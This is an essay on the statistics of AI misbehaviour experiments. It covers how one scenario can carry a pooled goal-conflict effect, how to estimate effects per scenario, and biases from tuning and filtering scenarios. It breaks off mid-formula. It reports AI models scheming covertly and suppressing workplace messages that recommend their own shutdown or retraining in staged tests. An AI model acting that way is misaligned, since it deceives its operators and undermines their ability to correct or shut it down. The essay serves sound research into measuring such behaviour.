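# Detecting when one scenario carries a factor's effect in AI misbehaviour experiments

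## How one scenario can produce an average effect

Researchers who study misbehaviour in AI systems mostly use staged scenarios. They give a language model a role, a task and material that contains an opportunity to do something its operators would not want, such as leaking a document or holding back an email. They run the scenario many times and count how often the model takes the opportunity. To learn what causes the behaviour, they change one factor, such as whether the model's goal conflicts with its operators' goals, and count again. Because any single scenario has quirks that could affect the result, they repeat the comparison in several scenarios and usually report one average effect.

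The average effect can come almost entirely from one scenario. The constructed data below cover six scenarios, A to F, each run 200 times without goal conflict and 200 times with it.

| Scenario | Misbehaving runs without goal conflict | Misbehaving runs with goal conflict | Difference (percentage points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 (20%) | 44 (22%) | +2 | 1.13 |
| B | 20 (10%) | 24 (12%) | +2 | 1.23 |
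| C | 100 (50%) | 104 (52%) | +2 | 1.08 |
| D | 10 (5%) | 10 (5%) | 0 | 1.00 |
| E | 60 (30%) | 56 (28%) | −2 | 0.91 |
| F | 4 (2%) | 80 (40%) | +38 | 32.7 |
| All six | 234 of 1,200 (19.5%) | 318 of 1,200 (26.5%) | +7 | 1.49 |

Goal conflict added a net 84 misbehaving runs, and scenario F accounts for 76 of them. The bottom row doesn't show this, so someone who reads only that row will think the result is solid. Misbehaviour rises from 19.5% to 26.5%. The usual test for two proportions divides that 7-point gap by its standard error, √(0.23 × 0.77 × 2/1,200), or about 1.7 points, where 0.23 is the misbehaviour rate over all 2,400 runs. The resulting z is about 4.1, and chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly once in 20,000 experiments. The same problem occurs in real experiments. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security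 Institute, reports that one test situation greatly drove its goal-conflict result.

### Terms

A *scenario* is one test situation with its own story, task and opportunity to misbehave. The table has six, labelled A to F. Some papers call a scenario an "environment", and psychologists working on the same problem call it a "stimulus". A *factor* is a feature that the experimenter switches on or off inside every scenario. In this example, the factor is goal conflict. A *run* is one sampled attempt by a model at one version of a scenario, which the experimenter scores as misbehaviour or not. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs of the same version can end differently. A *cell* is all the runs of one scenario at one setting of the factor. The table has twelve cells of 200 runs each.

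The *scenario effect* is the change in misbehaviour that the factor produces within one scenario. It can be measured as a percentage-point difference, which is the misbehaviour rate with the factor minus the rate without it. It can also be measured as an *odds ratio*, which is the odds of misbehaviour with the factor divided by the odds without it, so a value of 1 means no effect. In scenario F, 80 runs with goal conflict show misbehaviour and 120 do not, so the odds are 0.67. Without goal conflict, the odds are 4 to 196, or 0.02. The odds ratio, calculated from the unrounded odds, is 32.7. Scenarios can rank differently on the two measures. B and C both rise by 2 points, but B has a larger odds ratio because it starts from a lower rate.

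Every figure in the table is an estimate. With 200 runs per cell, a difference like A's has a standard error of about 4 points, so A's +2 and E's −2 could easily arise by chance if goal conflict had no effect in either scenario.

A *pooled effect* is a single effect computed from all scenarios together, under some weighting. Here every scenario has the same number of runs, so the pooled difference of 7 points is the average of the six scenario differences. If the experimenter had run F twice as often as each of the others, pooling the runs would have given 11.4 points, even if the rates in every scenario stayed the same.

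A *scenario-by-factor interaction* is a difference between scenarios in the size or direction of the factor's effect. F and A are the clearest candidate, because goal conflict changes the misbehaviour rate by 38 points in F and only 2 in A. A difference in baseline misbehaviour rates is not an interaction. The model misbehaves in half of C's runs and one in twenty of D's, but goal conflict barely changes either rate, so C and D show no sign of an interaction.

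### Three patterns behind one average

Very different sets of scenario effects can produce an average of 7 points over six scenarios. The next table shows three ways to distribute the same 84 additional misbehaving runs across the scenarios, using the example's starting rates. The last row is the original data.

| Pattern | A | B | C | D | E | F | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar effect everywhere | 5 | 9 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
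| Graded variation | 7 | 4 | 17 | 1 | 11 | 2 | 7 |
| One scenario | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 38 | 7 |

All three rows have the same totals, 234 and 318, and therefore the same z of 4.1, so nobody could tell from the pooled result which row produced it.

Statisticians face this problem when they combine medical trials. In *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) compared eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, whose results agreed with one another, with 80 invented studies whose results varied widely in both directions. They built the invented set so that the standard analysis gave the same mean and standard error for both, even though a doctor would want to treat patients quite differently in the two cases.

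Speelman and McGann (2020), in *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data About the Pervasiveness of Behavior*, did something similar with people instead of trials. They made up improvement scores for 50 test-takers, then increased their spread while keeping the mean at 57.36. Every version passed a significance test at p < .001. Everybody improved in the original version, but six of the 50 got worse in the most spread-out one.

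An effect will probably vary by degree from story to story, since stories differ in many ways that could each matter a little. In *Stimulus Plots*, Simonsohn (2025) reanalysed a psychology experiment on whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret misdeed when the misdeed was intentional. The experiment used 20 pairs of short stories, and the original paper reported only the two overall averages, 2.55 and 3.20. Simonsohn found a significant effect in 11 of the 20 pairs and little or none in most of the others. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspected that readers wanted to get him help, a motive the experiment was not about.

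An average near zero can also mislead. In a second experiment that Simonsohn reanalysed, participants chose partners for a task from photographs. On average, Black candidates were chosen about as often in an expansive pose as in a constricted one (23% against 22%). But for about half of the candidates, the pose made a significant difference, in one direction or the other. One candidate was chosen 47% of the time in the constricted pose and 13% in the expansive one.

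### Three claims

"Goal conflict raises misbehaviour" could mean at least three things, and the patterns bear on them differently.

It could mean that goal conflict can raise misbehaviour in at least one scenario. Scenario F alone supports this claim, because an increase from 4 to 80 misbehaving runs out of 200 is far larger than sampling error would produce, whatever happened in A to E. The claim holds under all three patterns, and it may be the one that matters to a safety team asking whether a failure is possible at all.

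It could mean that goal conflict raises misbehaviour *on average over these six scenarios*. This is also true under all three patterns, but the average is less useful under the one-scenario pattern. There, seven points doesn't describe the effect in any of the six scenarios, and the average depends heavily on F's weight, since doubling F's runs raises it to 11.4 points. Under the similar-effect pattern, doubling F's runs would only move the average from 7 points to 6.7.

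It could also mean that goal conflict raises misbehaviour *in most scenarios*, which is how many readers will understand an unqualified sentence. The similar-effect pattern supports this claim and the one-scenario pattern contradicts it. Four of the six differences in the example are positive, but three of those four amount to four runs in 200, about half a standard error or less. Under graded variation, the answer depends on how large a rise must be to count. All six scenarios in the graded row rise, but only three rise by 5 points or more, so the claim fails if a rise must be at least that large.

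Researchers usually go wrong by confusing the last two claims, because the standard analysis tests the average effect and the write-up then drifts towards a claim about "most" scenarios. Speelman and McGann criticise psychologists for a similar mistake, which is to test a group mean and then discuss how the individual mind works. They recommend counting the individuals who show the effect. Higgins and colleagues, writing about medical research, similarly argue that whether an effect exists in any study, and whether its direction is consistent, may matter more than whether it exists on average.

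### Counting runs and counting scenarios

The z of 4.1 is based on 2,400 runs. Counting every run is reasonable for a claim about the average over these six scenarios, but not for a claim about most scenarios, because the 400 runs of F show only what happens in F, and more runs of F would not change that.

The alternative is to treat the six scenario differences as six observations. Their mean is again 7 points and their standard deviation is 15.3 points, so the standard error is 15.3/√6, or 6.2 points. The ratio of mean to standard error, t, is about 1.1. With six observations, t must reach 2.57 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval runs from −9 to 23 points. The same calculation gives a t of 2.8 for graded variation and 8.2 for the similar effect, although z is 4.1 for all three patterns.

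More runs do not close the gap between the pooled z and t. If the experimenter collects 2,000 runs per cell instead of 200 and every rate stays the same, the pooled z rises from 4.1 to 12.9. The six differences are still 2, 2, 2, 0, −2 and 38, so t is still 1.1.

The reason is visible in the variance of the average effect. With k scenarios and n runs per cell it is

(B + W/n) / k

where B is the variance of the true effects between scenarios and W is the variance that comes from the randomness of single runs. Raising n shrinks W/n and leaves B alone; only a larger k shrinks both. In the example the six differences have a variance of 233 squared points, and the randomness of runs explains only about 15 of them. Even an unlimited number of runs would bring the standard error down from 6.2 points to about 6.0.

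Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the corresponding quantities for ordinary benchmark scores. They had 16 models attempt 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. Confidence intervals that pooled all the runs were about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those 99. For the typical model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval for new problems by at most 14%. The pooled standard error in the six-scenario example is wrong in the same two directions. At 1.7 points, it is slightly larger than the correct value of 1.6 for the average over these six scenarios, and less than a third of the 6.2 that a claim about new scenarios requires, which comes from treating each scenario as one observation.

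The number of independent sources in an experiment can matter more than the total number of items. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew sets of 100 mathematics problems either from 100 different templates or from 10 templates with ten variants each. Across draws, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with 10.

These two studies concern scores, so they are not exactly comparable to a factor experiment. When every scenario appears both with and without the factor, taking each scenario's difference removes the variation in how often scenarios provoke misbehaviour. The variation in the effect itself stays in B, so a few scenarios can be enough if the factor has a similar effect in all of them, as the t of 8.2 suggests.

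Wells and Windschitl (1999) make a similar distinction in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*. They criticise experiments in which one man represents all men and one woman represents all women. They argue that the sample size is then effectively one, however many participants take part, because any quirk of that man or woman looks like an effect of gender. They exempt designs in which the same stimulus appears in every condition, as it normally does in factor experiments on AI. F's story appears both with and without goal conflict, so the 38 points do come from switching on goal conflict in that story. The exemption does not cover whether the effect extends beyond F's story.

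Some AI evaluations already treat the scenario as the unit of analysis. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 nuclear policy scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 responses. They calculated rates within each scenario, averaged them with equal weight, and computed confidence intervals by resampling scenarios. Ecologists have long used the term "sacrificial pseudoreplication" for pooling repeated measurements of one unit as if they were independent. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies the term to repeated answers to a single question.

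Goal conflict has a real effect in F, even though t is only 1.1. A single extreme value among six inflates the standard error as well as the mean, so the t-test can miss such an effect. It also tests only the mean, so even a large t would not by itself show that most scenarios share the effect. More runs would help if the experimenter reads the results scenario by scenario, although there would still be only six scenarios. With 10,000 runs per cell, a true 2-point rise in A would be clearly distinguishable from zero, and the "most scenarios" claim for these six would then depend on whether a 2-point rise is large enough to matter.

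Extending any of these claims to untested scenarios requires a further assumption about how the experimenter chose the tested ones. Roughly, the assumption is that nothing known beforehand gave reason to expect larger effects in some of them than in others, which Higgins and colleagues call exchangeability. Wells and Windschitl point out that researchers often cannot define the population their stimuli are supposed to represent, and the same is true of scenarios that a research team invents.

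## Designing the experiment so that every scenario can show an effect

Five of the six scenarios in the constructed example show almost no effect of goal conflict. Goal conflict may really do little in those five, or the experimenter may have built them so that an effect couldn't show, for instance by mentioning the conflict in only half a sentence. The experimenter can't use statistics afterwards to tell which explanation is right, so they have to rule out the second one while designing the scenarios.

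### The same factor in every scenario

It can be hard to vary a factor in every scenario. Järviniemi and colleagues wanted to vary 12 factors in each of 11 environments but couldn't fit all of them into every story. They did not vary goal conflict in two environments, one about filtering spam and one about reviewing transcripts for signs of cheating, and their statistical model sets the effect of goal conflict to zero in both. Their goal-conflict result therefore comes from the other nine environments, which are built on four base stories.

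The setting of each factor was drawn independently of the others. If goal conflict usually came with a threat to replace the model in one scenario and came alone in another, the effects of goal conflict estimated in the two scenarios would measure different things.

The factor should also be about equally strong in every scenario. In the same study, goal conflict often took up several paragraphs of messages about a change in company strategy. The cues about whether misbehaviour would succeed were subtler, and the researchers give this as a reason for caution about their small effect. The same problem can arise between scenarios. If the conflict takes three paragraphs in F and one sentence in A, the gap between 38 points and 2 may only reflect how strongly the conflict was presented. One remedy is to write a single conflict message with slots for names and details, and put it in the same place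 in every scenario. The experimenter can then ask the model, in separate runs, what the company wants and whether that differs from its own assigned goal. This is a rough check, because a model can answer correctly and still ignore the conflict while working.

### Floors and ceilings

Misbehaviour is often too rare to study. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw none in the first versions of their environments. Even after many revisions, 74 of their 253 combinations of model and environment produced no misbehaving run. OpenAI's GPT-5 misbehaved in only one of the 11 environments. At the other extreme, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B misbehaved in 7,107 of 7,118 runs of the transcript-review environment, which left almost no room for a factor to raise the rate.

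Suppose a seventh scenario, G, gives 0 misbehaving runs out of 200 in both cells. The odds ratio is then zero divided by zero, and the result is compatible with a strong effect in either direction or with no effect. Corrections for zero counts will produce a number, but they can't add the missing information. If the true rates were 0.05% without goal conflict and 0.5% with it, the odds ratio would be about ten, yet neither cell would show any misbehaviour about a third of the time. Swapping the two rates would give an odds ratio of about a tenth and the same chance of seeing no misbehaviour in either cell.

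In G, there was no misbehaviour in 200 runs, so both rates are probably below 2% and the difference between them is probably within 2 percentage points of zero. This could be what matters to a safety team that cares about how often the model misbehaves. But G still shouldn't count as a scenario in which goal conflict "had no effect" on the odds.

### Tuning a scenario until the model misbehaves

An experimenter who keeps getting zeros will rewrite the scenario until something happens. The way they do it can manufacture the effect they are looking for, a problem that Järviniemi and colleagues discuss under the name *circular analysis*. It works like this:

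1. The experimenter writes a scenario with goal conflict switched on, runs it and sees no misbehaviour.
2. They change the wording or the task and run it again, still with goal conflict on, until misbehaviour appears.
3. They freeze the text and switch goal conflict off.
4. The rate drops, and they credit goal conflict with the difference.

The rate would tend to drop even if goal conflict did nothing, because a result picked for being extreme is usually followed by a less extreme one (*regression to the mean*). Part of the drop comes from luck in the test runs. Suppose ten drafts all have a true misbehaviour rate of 10%, with or without goal conflict, and each is tested 20 times with conflict on. The draft with the highest measured rate will show misbehaviour in about 21% of its runs on average. When that draft is tested with conflict off, its rate will average 10%, so goal conflict will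 seem to have an 11-point effect. Fresh runs of the chosen draft at both settings remove this part of the problem.

Fresh runs do not remove the other part, which arises because some edits raise misbehaviour only in combination with the conflict text, and others only without it. Suppose the drafts' true rates average 20% both with and without goal conflict, with a standard deviation of 6 points and a correlation of 0.5 between a draft's two rates. If the experimenter picks the draft with the highest rate under goal conflict out of ten, its rates will average about 29% with conflict and 25% without. That gap of nearly 5 points is real for the chosen text, so further runs will not shrink it. But it comes from the search, since goal conflict has no average effect across the drafts.

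Järviniemi and colleagues instead tested their edits on randomly drawn models and factor settings, and aimed to raise the average rate across the settings. In the example above, picking the draft with the highest average over an even mix of settings brings the expected gap to zero. But they turned goal conflict on in 75% of draws, because they expected more misbehaviour there, and a 75:25 mix in the same example leaves an expected gap of about 2.6 points. They acknowledge that this bias could arise and judge it too small to be a major limitation, which is plausible but hard to check without a record of the drafts.

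Tuning can also create differences between scenarios. Some of their environments needed only a couple of changes before misbehaviour appeared, while others needed around a dozen or a substantial rewrite. If someone tunes one scenario much harder than the rest, and only with the factor on, that scenario will tend to show the largest effect. It takes little effort to log how many drafts each scenario went through and which settings the experimenter tested them at, and the log lets readers check for uneven tuning.

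### Filtering scenarios by their results

Discarding scenarios can serve the same purpose as rewriting them. In *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 400 scenarios to study scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what the operators want. Language models wrote the scenarios. Four models then attempted each one with a long-term goal in their instructions and a light hint to pursue it. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least one model's attempt showed scheming. They then varied the goal, the hint and other factors across the 400 scenarios they had kept.

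They report that the goal has the largest effect on whether models scheme. Across models, scheming rates ranged from 22% to 32% with every factor off and from 74% to 81% with only the goal added.

The filter could inflate that rise. If each of the four models gets one attempt, a scenario with a 75% scheming rate under goal and hint will almost certainly pass. One with a 10% rate passes about a third of the time, and one with a 2% rate about one time in 13. The filter therefore mostly removes scenarios in which a goal and a hint have little effect. Suppose it removed half of the scenarios the generators wrote, and the goal had no effect in those. A 50-point effect across the remaining scenarios would then be a 25-point effect across all of them.

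The filter could not favour pressure, such as a warning that the model will be replaced if it fails, in the same way, because the filtering runs did not include it. Pressure alone added only 2 to 8 points. The filter could therefore explain some of the difference between the strong effect of a goal and the weak effect of pressure, but the difference is so wide that the filter probably doesn't explain all of it. Qwen3-8B and o1 were not used in the filtering, and with a goal they schemed about as often as the models that were. So the filter doesn't seem to have picked scenarios that lead only particular models to scheme, though it may still have picked scenarios in which goals have an unusually large effect.

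The scoring adds an error that could work in the other direction. The same AI judge, Qwen3-32B, did both the filtering and the final scoring. Against human labels, it had 83% accuracy, 83% precision (the share of flagged runs that humans also called scheming) and 100% recall (the share of human-labelled scheming that it flagged). With full recall, accuracy and precision can both be 83% only if the judge flagged every run in the sample, so this check gives no usable estimate of how often it correctly leaves a run without scheming unflagged. False alarms would probably make up a larger share of the flags when every factor is off, which would make the goal's effect look smaller than it is.

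Ruan and colleagues could measure the filter's influence by running a random sample of the discarded scenarios with and without the goal. Someone designing a new experiment could filter on whether the tools provided make the scheming action possible, regardless of what the model chooses to do.

### Variants of one story

Writing a new story takes much longer than changing a detail in an old one, so experiments tend to contain *scenario families*, groups of scenarios built from the same base story. The 11 environments of Järviniemi and colleagues come from six stories. In one family, an AI assistant picks out important workplace messages for the chief executive. The message it might suppress recommends shutting the AI down in one variant, cancelling improvements to it in another, and cancelling its wider rollout in the third.

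Three variants like these share anything odd about the base story, so they don't count as three separate confirmations. Suppose the experimenter in the constructed example had added four variants of scenario F, each with the same 38-point effect. Half of the resulting ten scenarios would show a large effect, and the average would rise from 7 points to 19. The t-statistic for the scenario differences would rise from 1.1 to 3.1, which is comfortably significant, even though goal conflict would still have an effect in only one story.

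How much a variant adds depends on how differently models behave in it. In the workplace-message family, Claude Opus 4.1 misbehaved in 22%, 23% and 22% of runs across the three variants, so they look almost interchangeable. In a family about an assistant that reads corporate email, Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved in 89% of runs of one variant and practically never in the other two. The effects of goal conflict could be more or less alike across variants than these misbehaviour rates are.

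Järviniemi and colleagues gave each member of a family of n variants a weight of 1/√n, so three variants together count as √3, or about 1.7, stories. With plenty of runs, that total would be right if the effects of the three variants had a correlation of about 0.37. They call the weighting somewhat unprincipled. They would have preferred a model that treats a language model's sensitivity in each environment as a draw from a distribution, but they had too few environments to get precise estimates from it. A simpler and stricter option is to average the effects within each family, then count each family once.

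### How many scenarios

Psychologists have debated this problem for decades, though their stimuli are pictures, words and short stories rather than scenarios. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, treat the stimuli in an experiment as a sample from a larger set, just like the participants. If the stimuli are few or vary a lot, the chance of detecting an effect can stay far below 100% however many people take part, and the same limit applies to adding runs in an AI experiment. Judd and colleagues recommend adding to whichever sample is smaller. With 300 participants and 10 stimuli, ten more stimuli will usually help much more than ten more participants. AI experiments are even more lopsided. Järviniemi and colleagues, for example, collected 628,653 runs from their 11 environments.

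*Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* (2022) cites simulations in which detecting smaller effects may take more than 100 stimuli, and proposes showing each participant only some of them. An AI lab could similarly save money by running each model on a different part of a large scenario set, as long as each model gets every scenario in its part both with and without the factor.

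Simonsohn thinks this tradition, in which he includes *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), has been solving the wrong problem. He, Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis argue that researchers should choose stimuli to make sure the effect arises for the hypothesised reason. They think five to ten stimuli can be more than enough for that purpose in many situations, and that how researchers choose them matters more than how many they have. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025) proposes *mix-and-match*, which replaces informal selection with systematic, reproducible sampling from different strata of possible stimuli. It also proposes a form on which researchers disclose how they chose their stimuli, and pairs the procedure with stimulus plots, which show the result for each stimulus.

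For AI scenarios, this could mean listing the settings, the model's possible roles and the kinds of misbehaviour in advance, then drawing scenarios from different combinations by a written rule. If the model always learns of the goal conflict through an angry email from the boss, even a thousand scenarios can't separate the effect of the conflict from the effect of the anger, whereas eight scenarios that convey the conflict in different ways could.

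Judd and colleagues are right about generalisation, though, and the number of scenarios it takes depends mostly on how much the true effect varies between them. Suppose the average effect is 7 points and the experimenter wants an 80% chance of detecting it in a test that treats scenarios as the sample. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 5 points, the experimenter needs about six or seven scenarios, even with unlimited runs in each. If the standard deviation is 15 points, the experimenter needs about 38. A small set can still support a broad claim when the results are unanimous. If five randomly drawn scenarios all clearly show the effect, the experimenter can be 95% confident that more than 55% of scenarios from the same source would show it. Ten out of ten raises that bound to 74%, and 30 out of 30 raises it to 90%.

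Wells and Windschitl warn against stopping at two or three scenarios, though they offer no formula for the right number. Even if positive and negative effects are equally common, two scenarios will agree in direction half the time.

With a fixed number of runs, adding scenarios leaves fewer runs for each one. If the 2,400 runs in the constructed example were spread over 24 scenarios whose effects varied as much as the original ones, the standard error of the average effect would fall from 6.2 points to about 3.4. But each cell would contain only 50 runs, too few to say much about any single scenario. Finding out whether one scenario carries the average requires both a reasonable number of scenarios and enough runs to estimate the effect in each.

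### How many runs in each

For planning, the standard error of the logarithm of an odds ratio is roughly

√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

where a and b are the misbehaving and other runs without the factor, and c and d are the same counts with it. At a 20% rate in both cells, 200 runs per cell give 40 and 160 twice, and the standard error is 0.25. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which on the original scale means dividing and multiplying the odds ratio by about 1.6. An estimate of 1.5 would have an interval from about 0.9 to 2.4, so the experimenter couldn't rule out no effect.

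Halving the width of the interval on the log scale takes four times the runs. With 800 runs per cell the factor falls from 1.6 to about 1.3. The base rate matters just as much:

| Misbehaviour rate in both cells | Factor either way, 200 runs per cell | Runs per cell for a factor of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.1 | about 1,630 |
| 5% | 2.5 | about 670 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 200 |
| 50% | 1.5 | about 130 |

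Rates near 100% behave like rates near zero, so an estimate of 95% is as precise as an estimate of 5%. Splitting the runs equally between the two settings usually gives close to the best precision. If the rates are similar, 400 runs split 75:25, as in the goal-conflict settings of Järviniemi and colleagues, give only as much precision as 300 runs split evenly.

Comparing a factor's effect between scenarios takes more data than estimating its average effect. With two scenarios, 200 runs per cell and a 20% rate, the standard error of the difference between the log odds ratios is 0.35, twice that of their average. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many runs as detecting the average effect, and detecting a difference half as large takes 16 times as many. For an 80% chance of a significant result at this sample size, one odds ratio would have to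 be about 2.7 times the other. F differs from A to E by far more than that, but smaller differences between scenarios could easily go unnoticed. A non-significant interaction test in a small experiment is therefore weak evidence that the factor has the same effect in every scenario.

### What to pre-register

Because many choices can favour one scenario, the experimenter should fix them in a public plan before collecting the main data. The plan should list the scenarios and their families, the exact text that switches the factor on, and the number of runs per cell. It should also specify whether the main result is an odds ratio or a percentage-point difference, how families will count, how differences between scenarios will be tested, and the smallest effect that will count as "showing" the factor's influence. Without a preset threshold, someone who has seen the results can pick whichever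 one makes the scenarios look consistent.

Rules for excluding scenarios near the floor can bias the results. A rule that drops any scenario with less than 5% misbehaviour when there is no goal conflict would remove F, the only scenario in the constructed example with a clear effect. Applying the threshold to the rate over both settings would keep F, at 21%, but only because goal conflict raises its rate. A scenario with 2% in both settings would still be dropped, so the remaining set would favour scenarios where the factor has an effect. The safest course is to report the counts for every scenario, including those too close to the floor for a useful odds ratio.

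Järviniemi and colleagues list their departures from their pre-registration, including three models they dropped as too expensive and a change to the baseline for one measure, which they say had very minor effects on the results. If researchers also listed each scenario they dropped, rewrote or added late, readers could judge whether the final set still gives the factor a fair test.

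## Estimating the effect in each scenario

Before averaging anything, the experimenter should estimate the effect of goal conflict in each scenario separately. Each scenario's results fit in a two-by-two table. These are the counts for A and F:

| Scenario and setting | Misbehaving runs | Other runs |
|---|---|---|
| A without goal conflict | 40 | 160 |
| A with goal conflict | 44 | 156 |
| F without goal conflict | 4 | 196 |
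| F with goal conflict | 80 | 120 |

Analysts usually work with the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, because odds ratios are lopsided. Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, give the example of a halving and a doubling, which should cancel out. The average of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25, but their logarithms, −0.69 and 0.69, average to zero, which means no effect. Reading each scenario's four counts row by row as a, b, c and d,

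log odds ratio = ln(c/d) − ln(a/b)

and its standard error is again √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d).

In A, the log odds ratio is 0.12 with a standard error of 0.25, which gives an odds ratio of 1.13 (95% interval 0.70 to 1.83). In F, the log odds ratio is 3.49 with a standard error of 0.53, which gives an odds ratio of 32.7 (95% interval 11.7 to 91.5). Most of the uncertainty in F comes from having only four misbehaving runs without goal conflict. With three such runs the odds ratio would be 44, and with five it would be 26.

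The percentage-point difference is simply p₁ − p₀, where p₀ and p₁ are the misbehaviour rates without and with goal conflict. With n runs per cell,

standard error = √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n)

The estimated effect is 2 points in scenario A, with a standard error of 4.1, and 38 points in scenario F, with a standard error of 3.6.

| Scenario | Log odds ratio | Standard error | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
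|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.25 | 1.13 (0.70 to 1.83) | +2 (−6.0 to 10.0) |
| B | 0.20 | 0.32 | 1.23 (0.65 to 2.30) | +2 (−4.1 to 8.1) |
| C | 0.08 | 0.20 | 1.08 (0.73 to 1.60) | +2 (−7.8 to 11.8) |
| D | 0.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 (0.41 to 2.46) | 0 (−4.3 to 4.3) |
| E | −0.10 | 0.22 | 0.91 (0.59 to 1.40) | −2 (−10.9 to 6.9) |
| F | 3.49 | 0.53 | 32.7 (11.7 to 91.5) | +38 (30.9 to 45.1) |

Only F's interval excludes no effect. Goal conflict could still have an effect in the other five scenarios, since their intervals all include an odds ratio of 1.3 as well. Precision depends on the scale. D's interval is the narrowest of the six in percentage points, but its odds ratio interval runs from 0.41 to 2.46 because the model misbehaved so rarely in both cells. F has the least precise log odds ratio, so pooled estimates that give precise rows more weight will give F the least.

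### Odds or percentage points

Whether there is an interaction can depend on the choice of scale. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds, but the second is 17 times as large in percentage points. If these rises came from two scenarios, their odds ratios would be about equal, but the second scenario would account for nearly all of the effect in points. Conversely, if goal conflict added 7 points in both C and D, taking C from 50% to 57% and D from 5% to 12%, the odds ratios would be 1.3 and 2.6. When scenarios start from different rates and the factor has an effect, equal effects on one scale nearly always mean unequal effects on the other.

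Järviniemi and colleagues prefer to measure effects in odds rather than percentage points, arguing that a 4-point rise from 1% to 5% is much more significant than one from 50% to 54%. Odds ratios can also be applied to other base rates without giving impossible probabilities, whereas adding F's 38 points to a scenario that starts at 70% gives 108%.

Some evidence from medicine supports this preference. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) report in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* that ratio measures have, on average, been more consistent across trials than differences in risk. They recommend pooling ratios unless there is a clear reason to expect differences in risk to be consistent. Misbehaviour in language models may not follow the same pattern, so this evidence supports starting with odds ratios but not ignoring percentage-point differences.

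Percentage points matter more to anyone who has to deal with the misbehaviour. Over a million runs, going from 1% to 2% adds 10,000 misbehaving runs, and going from 33% to 50% adds 170,000. Points are also easier to understand. Deeks and colleagues call the odds ratio the hardest of the common measures to understand, and note that authors often misread it as a ratio of rates. In F, misbehaviour is 20 times as common with goal conflict, but the odds ratio is 32.7. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a 2:1 odds ratio as "loosely" a doubling of the rate. That is about right for rare behaviour, but from a 50% base it only raises the rate to 67%.

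Reporting the ratio of rates instead would avoid that confusion, but the size of the effect would then depend on which outcome the researcher counts. In F, goal conflict makes misbehaviour 20 times as common but good behaviour only about 0.6 times as common. With the odds ratio, switching outcomes only inverts the value, from 32.7 to 1/32.7.

The effect in each scenario is worth reporting both as an odds ratio and in percentage points. A researcher can fit the model on the odds scale and convert the result to points, but the conversion needs a base rate. For example, an odds ratio of 2 adds 4.5 points at a base rate of 5% and 17 points at 50%. Deeks and colleagues warn that picking the scale on which the effects look most consistent can make the pooled estimate look more precise than it is, which is one more reason to pre-register the main scale.

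F stands out on both scales. If goal conflict had multiplied the odds in A as much as it did in F, A's rate would have risen from 20% to 89% rather than to 22%. An interaction that appears only in percentage points should be described more carefully. For example, the report could say that goal conflict multiplies the odds by a similar amount in every scenario, and so adds the most misbehaviour where it was already common. If the factor raises misbehaviour in one scenario and lowers it in another, the effects will have opposite directions on either scale.

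### Empty and nearly empty cells

If F had produced 0 misbehaving runs without goal conflict instead of 4, the odds ratio would be infinite and the formula for its standard error would contain 1/0. Statisticians call this problem *separation*. *An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* identifies strong effects and scarce data as the two main causes of separation. It is therefore especially likely in a scenario like F, where the factor has a very strong effect on a behaviour that is otherwise rare.

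The difference in points would hardly change, from 38 to 40. But its simple standard error would be slightly too small, because the formula treats the 0% as exact.

There are several ways to get a usable odds ratio:

| Method | F as observed, 4 and 80 misbehaving runs | F with 0 and 80 misbehaving runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain formula | 32.7 (11.7 to 91.5) | infinite, no interval |
| Add one half to each count | 29.2 (11.0 to 77.4) | 268 (16 to 4,360) |
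| Firth's penalised likelihood | 29.2 (12.2 to 90.2) | 268 (38 to 34,000) |
| Exact method | 32.4 (11.7 to 125) | 189 (34 to infinity) |
| Weak prior, log F(2,2) | 25.9 (11.2 to 75.2) | 132 (29 to 2,340) |

*Adding one half* to all four counts is the simplest fix. The R meta-analysis package metafor does this by default only for tables with a zero count (*Calculate Effect Sizes and Outcome Measures*). Deeks and colleagues point out that the correction usually biases the estimate towards no effect and makes it look less precise than it is. It can also produce a spurious effect when the two conditions have different numbers of runs. If a scenario had 300 runs with goal conflict and 100 without, and no misbehaviour in either, adding one half would give an odds ratio of 0.33, as if goal conflict had cut the odds by two thirds.

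*Firth's method* changes the quantity that the regression maximises. Ordinary logistic regression picks the coefficients β that give the observed data the highest log-likelihood, ln L(β). Firth's method maximises

ln L(β) + ½ ln|I(β)|

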